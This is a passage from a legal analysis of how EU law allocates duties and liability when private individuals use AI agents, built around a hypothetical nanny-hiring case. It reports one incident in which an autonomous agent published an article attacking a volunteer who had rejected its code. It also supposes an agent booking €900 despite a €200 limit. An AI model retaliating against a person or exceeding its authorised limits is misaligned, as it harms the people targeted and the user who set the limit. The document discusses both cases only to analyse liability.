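Even if a business had used the AI system, Clara would not have had every protection. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights before use generally does not cover private employment systems, so the supermarket would not normally have to do one of these assessments. They also note that individuals cannot sue under the Act. Clara can complain to a market surveillance authority, but she would first need some reason to suspect that an AI system had ranked her.

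A supermarket chain can turn away thousands of people, and its power over local jobs justifies duties that would be excessive for a parent who rejects one applicant. But 5,000 families might use the same subagent. If it wrongly penalises a gap in Clara's work history, she could be turned down for one job after another without any family having to tell her about the system. The combined effect can be as serious as a large employer's, even though the exemption makes sense for each family.

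Clara's protection also depends on how the company describes its business. If the company sold finished shortlists instead of access to the same software, it would have a deployer's duties towards her. This is a good reason for courts to look at what a company does and not just at how it describes its service, but it does not justify treating every company that supplies an AI system as the user.

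### Proposals for agents

Recent legal work on agents contains several ideas that could help people like Clara, although most of it is about businesses. Nannini and colleagues describe agents that companies use for functions such as customer service, recruitment and accounting. Their recruitment agent screens CVs using an employer's human resources database. They advise providers to start with a full list of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects.

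That advice suits personal agents too, because it would make the platform consider the candidates as well as Anna. Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. This matters more when the user is a private individual, because a company might notice that an agent had begun to rank people differently, whereas Anna may hire a nanny only once and have no earlier ranking to compare.

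Gardhouse and colleagues discuss consumer use mainly through examples. In one, a personal assistant books a medical appointment and has to share the user's medical history with the clinic, but not their financial information. Their broader concern is the "many-hands problem", in which several companies shape what an agent does and none has a complete view of the risks. They point out that companies providing tools for agents may be neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, so the law relies largely on contracts to get information from them.

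They suggest starting by pooling the information companies already collect under the Act, either in the AI Office or in another central body. They also want regulators to pay more attention to the tools, permissions and interfaces that shape an agent's behaviour. An authority with that information might notice that one recruitment subagent serves thousands of families, which no individual family could see. But central monitoring needs staff. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had 125 employees in late 2025 and that Germany's draft law provided for 100 full-time posts at its national authority.

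They also worry that the Act places relatively few duties on deployers, who may be best able to control an agent through its permissions and environment. This criticism is persuasive when the deployer is a company. With a personal agent, the platform often makes those choices and the user only accepts or rejects them. The criticism therefore supports new duties for platforms, but it does not show that platforms already have a deployer's duties.

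Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) draw on the same research in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, a shorter article on Tech Policy Press, so their criticism is not independent support for that research. They mention everyday personal tasks but do not discuss the exemption. They call for technical standards on how people can oversee autonomous agents, how providers should manage data that agents collect continuously, and how to measure accuracy when a task has no single correct answer. They also want the AI Office to explain what model providers must do about risks that arise only when several agents interact.

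Hacker and Holweg likewise want more specific rules on oversight. They propose minimum intervals for human review of autonomous agents in high-risk settings, with written records of the results. They would place this duty on deployers, so it would not help Clara unless legislators changed the exemption. They would also give anyone who becomes the provider of a high-risk agent a right to information from the company behind the underlying model. This could help a platform or subagent company that has to show its system complies.

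None of these proposals directly replaces the notice and explanation that Clara loses. The legislators could replace them by adding a narrow duty for providers that offer high-risk systems to private individuals. When such a system evaluates someone and has their contact details, the provider would have to tell them about the evaluation and, on request, explain the system's role in the result. Anna would remain exempt, and the provider would have to explain only what it knows. The main objection is privacy, because the notice could tell someone who did not apply to Anna that she is looking for a nanny. The duty should therefore cover only people who have applied or otherwise agreed to be considered.

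### Data protection and discrimination law

The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, and the GDPR deals more explicitly with companies that serve private users. Under Recital 18 of the GDPR, the household exemption does not cover controllers or processors that provide the means for private processing. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A social network therefore has to comply with the GDPR even when its users are only sharing family news.

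Under Recital 18 of the GDPR, the company keeps its own duties but does not take on the household's. Providers likewise keep their own duties under the AI Act. The recital therefore cannot serve as a model for transferring duties from one party to another.

The subagent company's duties to Clara depend on its role. If it handles her application only on Anna's instructions, it is probably a processor, with duties such as keeping the data secure. Clara's right of access applies to controllers, so she may have nobody to ask for access if Anna's processing is exempt. If the company also uses applications to improve its product, it is a controller for that purpose and has to inform Clara and respond to her requests about that use.

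Courts have interpreted the GDPR's household exemption strictly, so Anna may not qualify for it. She would then be a controller herself and would have to tell the candidates how she uses their data. The GDPR could therefore give Clara some of the information that the AI Act does not.

The *SCHUFA* judgment could also help Clara. Nannini and colleagues list Article 22 of the GDPR, on automated decisions, among the rules that apply to recruitment agents. If Anna simply interviews the first two people on the list, she draws strongly on the ranking, and Clara could argue that the subagent company has made an automated decision about her. If a court agreed, and the company was a controller, Clara could ask the company for meaningful information about the logic involved. This right is narrower than the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act, because it would not help Clara if Anna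 read all six applications and formed her own view.

EU discrimination law also covers access to private employment, including selection. Clara could have a claim if Anna rejected her because of her ethnic origin or sex, even if the bias came from the ranking. The claim would be hard to prove. In *Meister* (2012), a German company rejected a software developer twice without interviewing her or giving a reason. The Court held that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, but that a refusal to give any information could count as evidence of discrimination. Anna would therefore be unwise to ignore a serious complaint, although the AI Act does not require her to answer it.

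### Product liability

The revised Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 helps people who suffer certain kinds of physical or material harm. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and Member States had until that date to put it into national law. The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that run on a company's servers. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was at fault.

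Suppose Anna's agent can control her kitchen appliances, and a defect makes it switch on the oven while she is away. This starts a fire that spreads to the flat next door. Her neighbour can claim compensation from the platform as the agent's manufacturer, even though Anna used the agent privately. If the defect was in a subagent that the platform had integrated into its product, the neighbour may also have a claim against the subagent's manufacturer.

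A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. A court must also presume a defect if the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A provider's breach of the AI Act could therefore help an injured person, even though the Act gives them no right to sue.

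The directive would not help Clara. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used professionally. Injury includes medically recognised harm to mental health, but a lost job opportunity, discrimination or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself.

Agents that were on the market before the new rules remain under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether that directive covers software. A substantial modification, including one the company delivers through an update, can bring an older agent under the new rules. The new rules exclude free and open-source software outside a commercial activity. If Ben's home-made agent damages someone's property, that person would normally have to rely on national negligence rules.

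An incident in February 2026 shows another limit. Gardhouse and Oueslati report that an autonomous agent using OpenClaw wrote and published an article attacking a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. They do not identify who ran the agent, so it is unclear whether this was private use.

If a private individual in the EU had run the agent for personal purposes, the exemption would have removed any duty to label the article as AI-generated. The volunteer could still have used defamation law, and probably data protection law, since the article was available to an unlimited audience. Product liability law does not compensate for a damaged reputation alone. The volunteer would also have had to find the person running the agent, which is a practical reason for the Commission's view that agents should disclose whom they act for.

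### Contracts that agents make

Contract law separately determines who is responsible for an agent. Hacker and Holweg explain that the EU's E-Commerce Directive requires Member States to allow electronic contracts but has no general rule on who is bound when an autonomous system makes one. National laws have methods for attributing such contracts to the person who uses the system. The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts model laws, has non-binding rules on digital assistants for consumers that also attribute an assistant's acts to its user, with some exceptions.

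If Anna's agent books a hotel room, Anna is therefore normally a party to the contract, even if she never read the terms. Her lack of deployer's duties under the AI Act does not change this. EU consumer law lets her withdraw from many online purchases within 14 days, but not usually from a hotel booking for specific dates.

Businesses are also responsible for what their agents tell people. Hacker and Holweg discuss *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate agent, but the tribunal regarded it as part of the airline's website. The decision does not bind European courts, but they would have little reason to accept a similar argument from Anna's insurer.

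It is harder to decide who should bear the loss when an agent makes a mistake or exceeds its instructions. Suppose Anna sets a limit of €200 and her agent books a room for €900. Hacker and Holweg note that national rules on mistakes differ. They propose an EU rule on limits to an agent's authority, under which private instructions would not affect the other party unless it knew or should have known about them. Anna would then have to pay the hotel if it had no reason to suspect the limit. She might be able to recover the money from the platform, depending on her contract with it and national law.

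This protects the hotel but could be expensive for Anna. Hacker and Holweg also propose a "traffic light" system, in which people could see what an agent may do from standard grades of authority, and other agents could check it from machine-readable certificates. If Anna's agent presented a certificate with a €200 limit, this would show the hotel's agent that it could not accept €900. Likewise, if the insurer's certificate showed that its agent could not grant discounts, Anna could not rely on a discount that her agent had persuaded it to offer.

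They would also ban agents from concluding some transactions, or require stronger safeguards for those transactions, and they suggest €1 million as a possible threshold. That threshold might suit companies, but a private individual could lose all their savings in a much smaller transaction. A rule for personal agents would need a much lower threshold or one that users could set themselves.

Zhai (2026), in *Autonomous systems*, argues that new rules are unnecessary because existing contract law is flexible enough to deal with contracts formed by AI systems and with unexpected outputs. That is convincing for a restaurant booking, where ordinary rules on offer and acceptance give a clear answer. Common certificates would still be useful when two agents deal with each other across a border, because neither can easily check with a human whether the other has authority.

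Contract law can also bind Anna to a subagent company she has never heard of. If her agent agrees to pay €40 for a ranking, she may owe the money because the company reasonably relied on the agent's authority to buy the service. She could owe it even if a court found that she was not the subagent's deployer under the AI Act because she had not used it under her authority.
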